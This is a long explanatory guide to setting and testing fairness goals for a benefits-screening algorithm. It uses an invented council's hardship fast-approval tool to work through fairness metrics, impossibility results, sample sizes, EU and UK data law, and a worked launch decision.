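Group figures can look fine even when the tool treats individuals arbitrarily. Individual fairness requires it to treat similar people similarly. This can be written as |s(x) − s(y)| ≤ d(x, y), where s is the chance that the tool picks a person and d is the distance between two people. Defining d is difficult. Two applicants with the same income and rent may seem identical to an analyst, but a caseworker would notice that one of them has three children. The council could show caseworkers pairs of applications, ask which pairs deserve the same treatment, and check that the tool's results match their answers.

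Counterfactual fairness requires the decision to be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group. This is close to the question raised by direct discrimination. Testing it properly takes more than changing one field on the form, because if an applicant had grown up speaking the main language, she might also have a different job, a different income and fewer gaps in her records. The team needs a causal model of which of those differences would follow, and people can reasonably disagree about that model.

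Checks like these can find discrimination that group totals miss. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how a model can favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the two effects cancel out. Ferrara and his co-authors propose training a second model to predict people's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently.

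### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Researchers now apply the same ratio well outside hiring.

The council's tool fails the rule because 24% divided by 38% is 0.63. But a tool that made no mistakes would do even worse, with a ratio of 0.5, because it would pick exactly the 40% of group A and the 20% of group B who are entitled. The rule can therefore show that there is a difference to explain, but not that the tool caused it.

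The result also depends on which outcome the team counts. The tool leaves 62% of group A and 76% of group B in the ordinary queue, a ratio of 0.82, which would pass. Ratios can mislead when rates are very low or very high. Selection rates of 5% and 3.9% fail even though they are close together, while 95% and 76% just pass.

The rule is losing official support in the US. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). The federal employment commission also wants to rescind them and by October had sent its proposal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact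 Guidance*). The rule's arithmetic still works as a quick warning, but a council outside the US never had a legal reason to adopt the rule.

### Why a tool cannot equalise everything

The council might hope for a better model with equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal precision. Simple algebra rules this out in nearly all cases. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that is entitled, and let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates. Then:

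- Selection rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p
- Precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

If two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) but different base rates, their selection rates can match only if TPR equals FPR. Entitled people are then no more likely to be picked than people who aren't entitled, so the tool is no better than a lottery. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, therefore recommends comparing base rates before relying on equal selection rates.

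Precision has a similar problem. It falls when p falls, as long as the tool finds some entitled people and makes some wrong picks. That is why precision is 84% in group A and only 67% in group B. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) proved that this conflict exists.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for systems that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

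1. In each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% really have the property in question, and likewise for every other score. This is calibration.
2. People who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups.

A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can nearly meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so the council would face the same limit if it went back to caseworkers.

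The paper was written during a public argument over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists had found that it more often wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk and White defendants as low-risk. Others replied that it was well calibrated for both groups. Both findings could be true, because the journalists were looking at the second and third conditions and the tool's defenders at the first.

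#### A possible way out

The theorem takes base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider cases where people change their behaviour in response to the system, such as taxpayers who might be audited. An institution could first equalise the system's error rates, then adjust fines or rewards until both groups comply equally often. This makes the base rates equal, so precision becomes equal too. However, people in different groups may then face different penalties for the same decision.

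This would hardly help the council. People don't stop being poor when a tool gets better at identifying poverty, and paying two groups different amounts for the same need would create a new inequality.

### Choosing a measure anyway

The impossibility result means that the council must give something up, but it doesn't determine what. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend a particular measure. Penn and Patty compare the problem to asking a statistician whether a false alarm is worse than a missed case. The answer depends on who suffers from each mistake and how badly.

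The council can at least work out the consequences of each alternative. Picking 38% of group B would mean picking 760 people. Only 400 are entitled, so at least 360 of the picks would be wrong, compared with 160 now. To match group A's precision in group B while still finding 320 entitled people, the tool would have to cut its wrong picks from 160 to 60. That would require better information about non-native speakers. If the supplier instead required a higher score from them, the tool would miss more entitled people, which would make the main harm worse.

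Equal true positive rates are therefore a reasonable main goal for this tool, but the council should still publish the other figures. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that reporting a single measure can hide the trade-off people need to see.

#### If the records are wrong

The true positive rate is only as reliable as the caseworkers' past decisions. Suppose that last year caseworkers approved 400 non-native speakers and wrongly refused another 400, so 800 were entitled. If the tool picks 80% of the people caseworkers approved and 10% of the people they refused, it finds 360 of the 800, or 45%. The test would still give a true positive rate of 80%, because it counts only the approved 400 as entitled. If the true rate for native speakers is 80%, the test would show no gap between the groups when the real gap is 35 points.

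In this case the two groups would have the same real base rate, 40%. The gap between their selection rates, 38% and 24%, would have correctly indicated a problem, because those rates don't depend on the caseworkers' decisions. So if selection rates differ widely, the council should check its records before it accepts that one group is less often entitled. It could ask two experienced caseworkers to decide a random sample of the refused applications again, without seeing the original decisions.

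This check is still needed after the data has been adjusted. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 hiring study by Sariola and others, who resampled the data until the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

### Justifying the limit

The council still has to justify its limit of five percentage points. It can start by working out how many people the limit affects. With 400 entitled non-native speakers a year, a gap of five points means that 20 more of them wait than if the tool served both groups equally well. The council can then ask applicants and advice centres whether that is tolerable for a payment that covers food and rent. They may well say no, and the council would then have to lower the limit or explain why it can't.

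Small gaps appear by chance in almost any test, so a good tool would usually fail a limit of zero. The baseline can help set a ceiling, since a new tool should not widen an existing gap. The performance of the alternatives also matters. If a simple rule based on existing benefits reaches both groups with a gap of two points, a limit of five is hard to defend.

The council should set a minimum for every group, as Microsoft allowed its teams to do, in addition to limiting the gap between groups. A tool that finds 20% of entitled people in both groups has no gap, but it is nearly useless to both. Without a minimum, the easiest way to meet the goal may be to make the tool worse for native speakers.

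The council should also decide in advance how it may close a gap. It can improve the form, the data or the target variable. Setting a lower passing score for one group would be quicker, but it means treating people differently because of the group they belong to. For some protected characteristics this could amount to direct discrimination, so the council should get legal advice first. A tool that meets the limit could still be unlawful, because a court could find that a four-point gap has no adequate justification.

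### People who belong to several groups

A tool can meet an equality goal for each characteristic separately but miss it for people who have two of those characteristics. Suppose the council divided its 3,600 entitled applicants by both language and disability.

| Entitled applicants | Number | Picked | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, not disabled | 2,400 | 1,944 | 81% |
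| Native speakers, disabled | 800 | 640 | 80% |
| Non-native speakers, not disabled | 340 | 272 | 80% |
| Non-native speakers, disabled | 60 | 33 | 55% |

The tool finds 80.8% of all native speakers and 76.3% of all non-native speakers, a gap of 4.5 points. It finds 80.9% of people without a disability and 78.3% of disabled people, a gap of 2.6 points. Both gaps are within the limit, but nearly half of the disabled non-native speakers have to wait.

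The council has to adjust the five-point limit for each combination according to how many people the test covers, because Ferrara found that fixed thresholds often give false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. For a group of 60, the council could write a goal about procedure instead. Two caseworkers would read all 27 missed applications and look for a common cause, such as a medical letter in another language that the tool ignores.

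### Goals that are not ratios

A confusion matrix includes only people who managed to apply. The Alan Turing Institute's *Introduction to the principle of fairness* says that fairness requires at least avoiding discrimination, and that teams should also consider wider inequalities. For the council, that includes whether people can use the service, understand it and challenge it. These aims can be as vague as "fair", but the council can make them checkable in the same way.

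| Aim | A goal that someone can check |
|---|---|
| Accessibility | Ten disabled people, including users of screen readers, try the form with their own equipment. The council fixes every fault that stops one of them before launch. |
| Language | Applicants can read the form and the letters in the five languages most common among low-income residents, and can speak to an interpreter within one working day. |
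| A route without the tool | Anyone can apply by phone or in person. On average, these applicants wait no longer than people in the ordinary queue. |
| Explanation | Ten applicants read a sample letter. At least eight can explain why the person is still waiting and what she can do about it. |
| Appeal | A caseworker looks at any request for faster payment within two working days and can approve it on the spot. |

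The speed of the alternative route matters because a slow one would penalise the people who need it most. For the appeal goal, the caseworker's power to change the decision matters as much as the deadline, because a prompt reply from someone without that power would meet a goal that set only a deadline.

Microsoft's 2022 standard had a similar division. Its fairness goals used measured differences where possible, and a separate inclusiveness goal required systems to comply with the company's accessibility standards.

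### What counting leaves out

Some people object to the whole approach because it narrows equality to what an organisation can count. A council that hits its five-point target may stop thinking about whether the payments are large enough, whether applicants find the process humiliating, or why one group is poorer. Staff also tend to focus on whatever the target covers. Leslie and colleagues acknowledge that such measures capture little of a system's wider design and purpose. The measures also require data on protected characteristics, which may be missing or unreliable.

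The objection is a good argument against relying on one number, but without any figures the council could describe almost any result as fair, and the applicants who wait longest would find it hard to prove otherwise. Researchers had to count patients' illnesses to expose the bias in the American hospital model. Measurement also helps people with little influence hold an organisation to its goals.

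The council can reduce the danger by including goals without ratios and by listing the problems its measures don't cover in its statement. Having applicants and advice centres help choose the goals would be better still. None of this would make the payments larger, and the council shouldn't suggest that a good test result settles whether they are large enough.

### A statement for the council's tool

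The invented council could publish the following page before it tests the tool.

> **Fairness position statement for the hardship fast-approval tool**
>
> The head of benefits, two caseworkers, a data analyst, the safeguarding lead and three people who have applied for hardship payments completed this statement on 2 June.
>
> The tool picks out applications from people who are clearly entitled to a payment, and we pay them within two days. A caseworker reads every other application. The tool never refuses anyone.
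>
> We have set six goals.
>
> 1. The tool will pick a similar share of the entitled people in each group (the "true positive rate"). The gap will be no more than 5 percentage points between native and non-native speakers, or between disabled people and others. The share will be at least 70% in each of these groups.
> 2. Two caseworkers will read every entitled application from a disabled non-native speaker that the tool misses in the test. We will correct any shared cause before launch.
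> 3. A caseworker will read every application with a comment or a shared bank account on the day it arrives, before we pay. We will test this with 100 made-up applications, all of which must reach a caseworker.
> 4. People can apply online, by phone or in person, with an interpreter if they need one. Those who don't use the online form will wait no longer, on average, than people in the ordinary queue.
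> 5. Our letters will explain why someone is still waiting and how to ask for faster payment. A caseworker will answer these requests within two working days. Before launch, at least eight out of ten applicants must understand a sample letter.
> 6. If the tool pays someone by mistake and they answered our questions honestly, we will not ask for the money back.
>
> We chose the first goal because entitled people who have to wait may go without food or fall behind with rent. About 400 non-native speakers qualify each year, so a gap of 5 points would affect about 20 of them. We can't promise a gap of zero, because small differences arise by chance.
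>
> We did not promise to pick the same share of all applicants in every group, because the groups may differ in how many people qualify. We will publish those shares anyway, along with the number of wrong picks in each group.
>
> We will test the tool on last year's applications. Our caseworkers may have refused some people wrongly, so two of them will decide a random sample of refusals again without seeing the first decision.
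>
> These goals do not cover people who never apply, or whether the payments are large enough. We will report separately on who is not applying by 30 November.
>
> The head of benefits is responsible for all six goals. We will not launch the tool unless goals 1 to 5 are met. Only the elected council can change a goal, and it must do so in public before the test begins.
>
> If you think we have chosen the wrong goals, you can tell us by 30 June by phone, in writing or at any council office. We will publish the comments and our replies, including our reasons when we disagree.

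## Testing against the goals and deciding whether to launch

To test the tool against its published goals, the invented council has to know which past applicants were disabled and which were non-native speakers. It also needs enough applicants in each group for the results to be meaningful. Many organisations don't record these characteristics, partly because the law restricts how they can use this data.

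### Using protected data lawfully

European privacy law gives extra protection to some kinds of information, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. An organisation needs a specific legal ground to use this information, even to look for discrimination. Disability usually counts as health data. Sex, age and first language are not on the list, although first language can reveal ethnic origin.

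The EU AI Act originally gave such a ground only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added an Article 4a that extends it to deployers, and to systems that are not high-risk. The lawmakers reasoned that deployers can cause bias too, and that other tools, such as those that score applications for permits, can also keep people out of public services. The article already applies, although the main duties for high-risk systems don't yet. An organisation may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary, on six conditions:

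- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough;
- the organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, for example by replacing names with codes;
- it controls and records who has access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner;
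- its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

If the council holds the disability data and the supplier holds the model, the ban on sharing means the council can't send that data to the supplier. It could instead send the applications without the disability data, get the tool's picks back, and compare the results for each group itself.

Nobody has defined "strictly necessary" in technical terms. According to Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, the group drafting European standards on data and bias did not address the original version of this rule because it was a permission rather than a requirement, and because the group had little earlier work to draw on. Mondaq reported that Europe's data protection authorities listed the planned extension among their concerns in January 2026. The final text keeps the strict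 wording and applies the same safeguards to everyone. It also states that the extension does not oblige anyone to look for bias, so a deployer can't be forced to do so under this article.

The route is simpler in Britain, where the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. They need a written policy, they can't use the data to make decisions about a particular person, and they must stop using someone's data if that person objects in writing. A British public body would find it hard to argue that privacy law prevented it from testing, especially after the Bridges judgment.

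### Surveys, third parties and guesses

An organisation that doesn't hold the data has three main ways to get it.

| Method | How the council would use it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | Ask applicants about disability and language, separately from the application | People who don't answer may differ from those who do |
| Trusted third party | A statistics office links the tool's picks to its own records and returns only totals for each group | Missing matches and outdated or ill-fitting categories |
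| Inference | Estimate ethnic origin or language from surnames and postcodes | Wrong guesses, which usually make a gap look smaller |

Surveys let people describe themselves, which matters for disability because official records miss many disabled people. But someone who needs money for food may not feel free to refuse a survey, or may fear that an honest answer will count against them. The council should survey applicants after it has decided their applications, and keep the answers from caseworkers.

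Suppose 60 of 100 entitled disabled applicants answer the survey, and the tool finds 48 of them, or 80%. It finds only 24 of the 40 who didn't answer. The real rate is 72%, but the council would report 80%. The council can't see the disability status of people who skipped the survey, but it can at least check whether they had a lower selection rate overall.

A third party can fill some of these gaps, as the Dutch statistics office did for the investigation of DUO. The statistics office already holds the sensitive data, so the council sends it the tool's picks and never sees anyone's ethnic origin. If the office's totals are enough for the test, the council may no longer be able to argue that it strictly needs individual data. The matching can go wrong, however, because people who have moved often, or whose names officials have spelled in several ways, are harder to find in a register, and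 they are disproportionately migrants. The office may also record country of birth when the council's goal concerns language, and it may withhold totals for very small groups to protect privacy.

Inferring applicants' native language from their surnames requires nothing from them, but it is the least reliable of the three methods. Suppose the tool finds 80% of entitled native speakers and 60% of entitled non-native speakers. Suppose also that the surname method is right about 70% of the people it labels as non-native speakers and 95% of those it labels as native speakers. The council would then measure 66% for the first group (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80) and 79% for the second (0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 60), so a 20-point gap would look like 13 points. This calculation assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to how the tool treats people. If migrants with local-sounding surnames also have simpler applications,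 the method could exaggerate the gap.

Inferring a sensitive trait doesn't avoid the legal restrictions either, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information indirectly revealing such a trait gets the same protection. Surnames also don't show whether someone has a disability. The council would do best to use a survey for disability and a register for language, if one exists, and to use inference only for a rough first look.

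### How many cases the test needs

A tool usually does better on files it was trained on, so the test needs files that the supplier did not use in training. Suppose the supplier trained the tool on 7,500 of last year's 10,000 applications and set aside the other 2,500. Those 2,500 include applications from 800 entitled native speakers (group A) and 100 entitled non-native speakers (group B). The tool finds 640 people in group A and 80 in group B, which is 80% of each group.

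The gap is zero, but a different 100 people could easily have given 75% or 85%. The usual approximate formula for the 95% margin of error on a gap is:

> margin = 1.96 × √[ pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB ]

Here p is the share of entitled people the tool finds in each group, and n is the number of entitled people in the test. For the council:

> 1.96 × √[ 0.16/800 + 0.16/100 ] = 1.96 × √0.0018 = 0.083

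The result is therefore compatible with a gap of about 8 points in either direction. The council's limit is 5 points, so even though the two rates are identical, the test doesn't show whether the tool meets the goal.

To find out how many people from group B would bring the margin down to 5 points, the council can rearrange the formula:

> nB = pB(1 − pB) / [ (0.05/1.96)² − pA(1 − pA)/nA ] = 0.16 / (0.000651 − 0.0002) ≈ 355

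Only 20% of group B's applicants are entitled, so the council needs about 1,775 of their applications for the test. It receives 2,000 a year, so it could use nearly all of last year's files, but then the supplier would have to train on older ones. Adding more native speakers to the test helps only a little. With 3,200 of them, the council would still need 267 entitled people from group B.

| Entitled native speakers in the test | Entitled people in the other group | Margin if the tool finds 80% of each |
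|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100 | 8.3 points |
| 800 | 355 | 5.0 points |
| 3,200 | 400 | 4.2 points |
| 3,200 | 60 | 10.2 points |

Even a sample of 355 is enough only if the measured gap is zero or favours group B, which will happen only about half the time for a tool with no real gap. To have an 80% chance of proving that a perfectly equal tool meets the limit, the council should replace 1.96 with 2.80. It then needs about 1,350 entitled people from group B if it has 800 from group A, or about 600 if it has 3,200.

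#### "No significant difference"

A supplier might offer the council weaker evidence by reporting only that it found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Suppose the tool had found 80% of the 800 and 72% of the 100. The best estimate of the gap would be 8 points, with a margin of 9 points, so the real gap could be anything from 1 point in group B's favour to 17 points against it. Because that range includes zero, the supplier's statement would be true. It is easier to make this statement after a smaller test, because the margin is wider.

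The council should therefore agree on three possible results before the test. The tool meets the goal if the whole range lies within 5 points and misses it if the whole range lies outside. If the range is partly inside and partly outside, the result is unresolved and the council does not launch, because it promised in its statement to launch only if the tool met the goals. Some statisticians would use a 90% range, which is defensible if the council chooses it before seeing the results. That would cut the margin for groups of 800 and 100 people to 7 points, which is still too wide.

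Tests of real systems are often too small to find a gap of this size. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing models that predict patients' risks, gives the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect as (z₁ + z₂) × √[ 2p(1 − p)/n ], where n counts only the people in the smaller group who have the outcome in question. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ + z₂ is 2.80. With 100 entitled non-native speakers, the council could reliably detect only a gap of about 16 points or more.

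In simulations for *KAISEN*, a test detected a real 5-point gap 9% of the time with 500 patients in each group and 73% of the time with 8,000. These group sizes are much larger than the council's because they count all patients, including those without the outcome. All 78 groups in the method's benchmark had fewer than 8,000 patients, and the median group had 308.

#### Repeatable results

A verdict close to the limit can also change for reasons unrelated to the applicants. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) tested the same models under different numerical settings, such as how precisely the computer rounds its calculations. Six of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose range included the 5-point limit changed, but none of the other 43 did. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and many of the verdicts relied on the same records. The council needs verdicts on whether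 two groups are reliably equivalent, and verdicts of that kind changed both when the range included the limit and when it did not. The council should therefore test the tool with the settings it will use after launch.

It should also count people rather than applications. In one medical dataset from the same study, two groups had 43 and 31 hospital readmissions, but these came from only 38 and 24 patients. If one family applies to the council five times, the tool will probably make the same mistake each time, so those five files contain much less information than files from five different families.

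#### Is this standard too strict?

Someone could reasonably object that rules like these would block useful tools, because few organisations have a year of unused files from every minority group. If the council's tool works as well as it seems to, it would also speed up payments to 2,880 entitled people a year, so every three months of further testing makes about 720 of them wait longer.

The council could reduce the problem by adding files from earlier years, if the entitlement rules haven't changed much. Several councils that buy the same tool could also each run the test and share only the totals, although a gap in one town might not show in the combined figures. The council could adopt a wider limit, but it would have to do so in public before the test and explain to applicants why 8 points is acceptable. It shouldn't treat an unresolved result as a pass and launch, because the groups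 with the fewest members would then get the least protection.

### Groups too small to test

For some groups, no realistic amount of data will be enough to detect bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) includes a way to calculate how extreme a result must be to count as evidence of bias in a group of a given size. For very small groups, even the most extreme possible result may not meet that threshold.

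The council can see this in the selection rates. The tool leaves 62% of native speakers' applications in the ordinary queue. Suppose six people apply in a rare language and the tool leaves all six in the queue. Even if the tool treated them exactly like native speakers, this would happen by chance 5.7% of the time (0.62⁶), just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. With seven people, the figure would be 3.5%.

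A very large gap can show up even in a small sample. In the earlier example, the tool found 33 of 60 disabled non-native speakers, or 55%. The margin of error is about 13 points, so the real rate is almost certainly well below the 81% for native speakers without a disability. The council can look for the cause without collecting a bigger sample first.

When the numbers are inconclusive, the council can, besides reading the files, write 20 realistic applications with the help of an advice centre and change one detail at a time, such as the language of a medical letter, to see whether the tool's answer changes. This won't give a rate for the group, but it can uncover a specific fault. If the council can't do this for a group, it can have a caseworker read that group's applications on the day they arrive, provided it identifies them by something relevant to the work, such as an untranslated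 document, rather than by ethnic origin.

### Checking the old decisions

The margin of error accounts only for chance, not for wrong decisions in the old files, so two caseworkers will decide a sample of the refused cases again.

Suppose they re-decide 100 of the 400 refusals from group B in the test and find that five applicants were entitled after all. That suggests about 20 of the 400 were wrongly refused. If the tool picks 10% of those 20, as it does with other refused applicants, it finds 82 of 120 entitled people. Its true positive rate falls from 80% to 68%, below the council's minimum of 70%. The estimate of five in 100 is uncertain, so the true positive rate could be anywhere between about 58% and 74%.

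Here, re-deciding cases matters more than adding several hundred test files would. The council didn't explain in its statement how the re-decided cases will count towards the verdict. It should have settled this in advance, because it will be tempting to treat an inconvenient finding as background information.

### Comparing the tool with the baseline

Equal true positive rates don't guarantee that the new process is better than the old one. The council can run the same applications through both. Suppose last year's average waits, 20 days for native speakers and 30 for the others, also apply to entitled people and stay the same for everyone left in the queue. With the tool, the average waits for entitled people would be:

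- Native speakers: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 days
- Non-native speakers: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6 days

The gap among entitled applicants falls from 10 days to 2. Among all applicants, it stays at about 10 days because the tool picks fewer people from group B. The council should publish both figures, since an advice centre will probably hear from people affected by the larger gap.

The comparison should also include the simple rule based on existing benefits.

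### A trial run that affects nobody

Old files can't show whether the tool will work with the current form and applicants. In a trial run, often called shadow mode, the tool processes each new application, but caseworkers decide every case as before without seeing its output. An analyst later compares their decisions with what the tool picked.

Practical faults tend to appear at this stage. For example, the live form may send an empty field where the old files had a zero, or scanned letters may arrive after the tool has produced its result. Caseworkers also still decide independently of the tool, which they won't do after launch.

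Three months would bring in about 500 applications from non-native speakers, 100 of them from entitled people. That gives the same 8-point margin as the test on old files, and the council would need almost 11 months to collect 355 applications from entitled people. A short trial run can therefore help find faults and check that the results resemble the earlier test, but it can't establish on its own whether the system meets the 5-point goal. A live pilot, like the one Amsterdam ran for its welfare screening tool, can reveal more because staff act on the results, but it also exposes real people to the system's mistakes.

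### Testing with the staff

The council's register includes a guess that caseworkers will treat the ordinary queue as a sign of a doubtful claim. In an experiment to check this, ten caseworkers each read 40 made-up applications. Half, chosen at random for each caseworker, carry a note that the tool did not pick them. If caseworkers request more evidence in 45% of the cases with the note and 30% of those without it, the difference is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The real margin is somewhat wider, because one suspicious caseworker affects 40 readings. The council could then hide the tool's output from caseworkers, which would probably work better than training them to ignore it.

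The safeguarding goal needs a different kind of proof. Even if all 100 made-up applications reach a caseworker, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 30 applicants a year who have fled a violent partner, that could mean almost one dangerous payment a year. A bigger test would lower the 3% limit slowly. It is better to take the decision away from the model and program a fixed rule that sends every such application to a caseworker. Someone can inspect that rule line by line, then use the 100 test cases to check that it works in practice.

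### After a miss

Suppose the test on a full year of unused files shows that the tool finds 80% of entitled native speakers and 68% of entitled non-native speakers. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the tool clearly misses the goal. Before adjusting anything, the council and its supplier should find the cause by reading the applications of the 128 entitled non-native speakers the tool passed over.

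If the target variable is wrong, the supplier needs a new one. If the files contain too few people from one group, or record them badly, the supplier needs better data. A different type of model may help if the existing one misses patterns that matter only for a small group. The council could also lower the score that an application needs for fast approval. More entitled people in both groups would then get fast approval, but there would also be more wrong payments, and the gap might not narrow.

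Sometimes the process is easier to change than the tool. A non-native speaker whom the tool misses waits 30 days because the ordinary queue is slow. If the council hired enough caseworkers to cut the wait to 10 days, each mistake would do much less harm. But the tool would still fall short of its goal, and the council could launch it only after changing the goal in public. If none of this works, the council should drop the tool and use the money for the caseworkers or the simple rule.

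Every new version needs a new test on files that nobody has used to build or choose it. A tool with an unacceptable gap might have a 1 in 40 chance of passing by luck. If the supplier tries ten unrelated versions, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰). The test report should include the number of versions tried.

#### Corrections that may be unlawful

Permission to use sensitive data for a test does not extend to treating people differently because of it. Improving the form, the target or the data for everyone is fairly safe, but some other corrections are riskier.

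| Correction | Does the tool need to know a new applicant's group? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change the target, form or inputs for everyone | No | Low |
| Change the passing score for everyone | No | Low, if the council checks the effect on each group |
| Give some groups' files more weight in training | No | Uncertain, and varies by country |
| Set a different passing score for each group | Yes | High for most protected characteristics |

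In Britain, a lower passing score for one ethnic group would normally be direct discrimination against the others, and an organisation can't justify that by pointing to a good aim. But the Equality Act allows more favourable treatment of disabled people and sometimes requires adjustments for them. Direct age discrimination can also be justified in some cases. British and EU law both allow some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but the EU's Court of Justice has rejected automatic and unconditional preference in hiring. In the US, a 1991 law forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

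Separate passing scores are also hard to reconcile with Article 4a. The organisation would need data on every new applicant's group for as long as it used the tool, but the article requires it to delete sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

Reweighting, which Amsterdam tried, falls in between. The supplier uses group membership during training, but the finished tool applies the same rule to everyone. Some lawyers would see this as repairing faulty data, and others as building in a preference at an earlier stage. The council should try the corrections in the table's first row before considering reweighting.

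#### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative achieves the same aim while putting the affected group at less of a disadvantage. In US employment law, an employer can defend a practice with disparate impact by showing that the job requires it, but the worker can still win by identifying an effective alternative that the employer refused to adopt. In Europe, the organisation has to justify its practice, and a court will consider whether a less harmful one would have worked. The Dutch authority did the same when it examined Dazure's use of postcodes.

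AI makes the search easier because a developer can train many versions of a model at little cost, and versions with similar overall accuracy often make mistakes about different people. The council's supplier might compare four options on last year's files.

| Option | Native speakers found | Non-native speakers found | Gap in points | Entitled people found per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 80% | 68% | 12 | 2,832 |
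| Trained on the final decision | 80% | 74% | 6 | 2,856 |
| The same, without the employer field | 79% | 78% | 1 | 2,840 |
| Simple rule based on existing benefits | 62% | 60% | 2 | 2,224 |

The tool without the employer field almost closes the gap and finds eight more people than the original. The council would struggle to justify using the original after seeing this table. The simple rule also has a small gap, but it falls below the 70% minimum for both groups.

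There is always another version to try, so the council should decide beforehand how long to search and which kinds of change to consider. It should keep the results, including those for the versions it rejected. Some companies may prefer not to search, because a court could later learn from the record that they knew of a better option. But a company that never searched would have little evidence to offer if a European court asked it to justify its choice.

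### The launch decision

The supplier tests the version without the employer field on files from two earlier years, which nobody has used to train or choose it. The council then puts the evidence for every launch condition in one table.

| Goal | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Language gap of at most 5 points | 79% and 78% found; gap of 1 point, margin of 3 | Met, if the old decisions are right; caseworkers re-decided 400 refusals and reversed none |
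| 1. Disability gap of at most 5 points | No gap among people who answered the survey, but 40% did not answer | Unresolved |
| 2. Read missed cases from disabled non-native speakers | The tool ignored foreign medical letters; supplier corrected this | Met |
| 3. Comments and shared accounts reach a caseworker | 100 out of 100, with a fixed rule in the software | Met |
| 4. No slower without the online form | Phone applicants waited 24 days; the ordinary queue took 22 | Missed |
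| 5. Applicants understand the letter | 9 out of 10 | Met |

The council does not launch. Four good results can't make up for the extra wait for people who apply by phone, because those applicants don't benefit from the better letter. The council can add staff to the phone line and run a second survey without a new model.

The head of benefits owns the goals, but she probably also asked for the tool and promised savings, so someone outside the project, such as the council's legal officer, should also sign the record. It needs to include the exact version of the tool, the dates of the test files, the number of versions tried, any disagreement within the team, and the reasons for the decision. If the council later launches the tool with a condition attached, the record should also include a deadline for meeting it and the name of the person who will switch the tool off if the council misses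 the deadline.

### From the supplier to the council

Deployers of high-risk systems receive only the instructions for use. This changes if a deployer becomes a provider itself, for example by substantially modifying the system or using an ordinary tool for a high-risk purpose. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe the system's known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

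The council is an ordinary deployer, so it should write similar rights into the contract. It needs the results for each group, the number of people those results are based on, a description of the files used for training, and access to run its own tests. It also needs notice before the supplier changes the model, and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one. In return, it should tell the supplier about any faults it finds, because other councils may have the same tool.

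#### The draft European standard on bias

A supplier may one day offer a certificate of compliance with prEN 18283, the planned European standard for managing bias in AI systems. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing it to support the AI Act. Once the EU's official journal lists such a standard, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers may still comply in other ways.

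The standard is not finished. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the committee aimed to send the draft to the European Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry. In July, a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), still listed the standard as under development. The German standards body DIN now offers a draft edition dated November 2026 on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

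The last steps may be quicker than usual because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that, if the enquiry on one of these standards is positive, they can skip the formal vote and defer comments to the next version. A positive result isn't certain. The committee's draft standard on quality management received 1,288 comments and did not get enough support in its enquiry in January 2026, although a final version had appeared by July.

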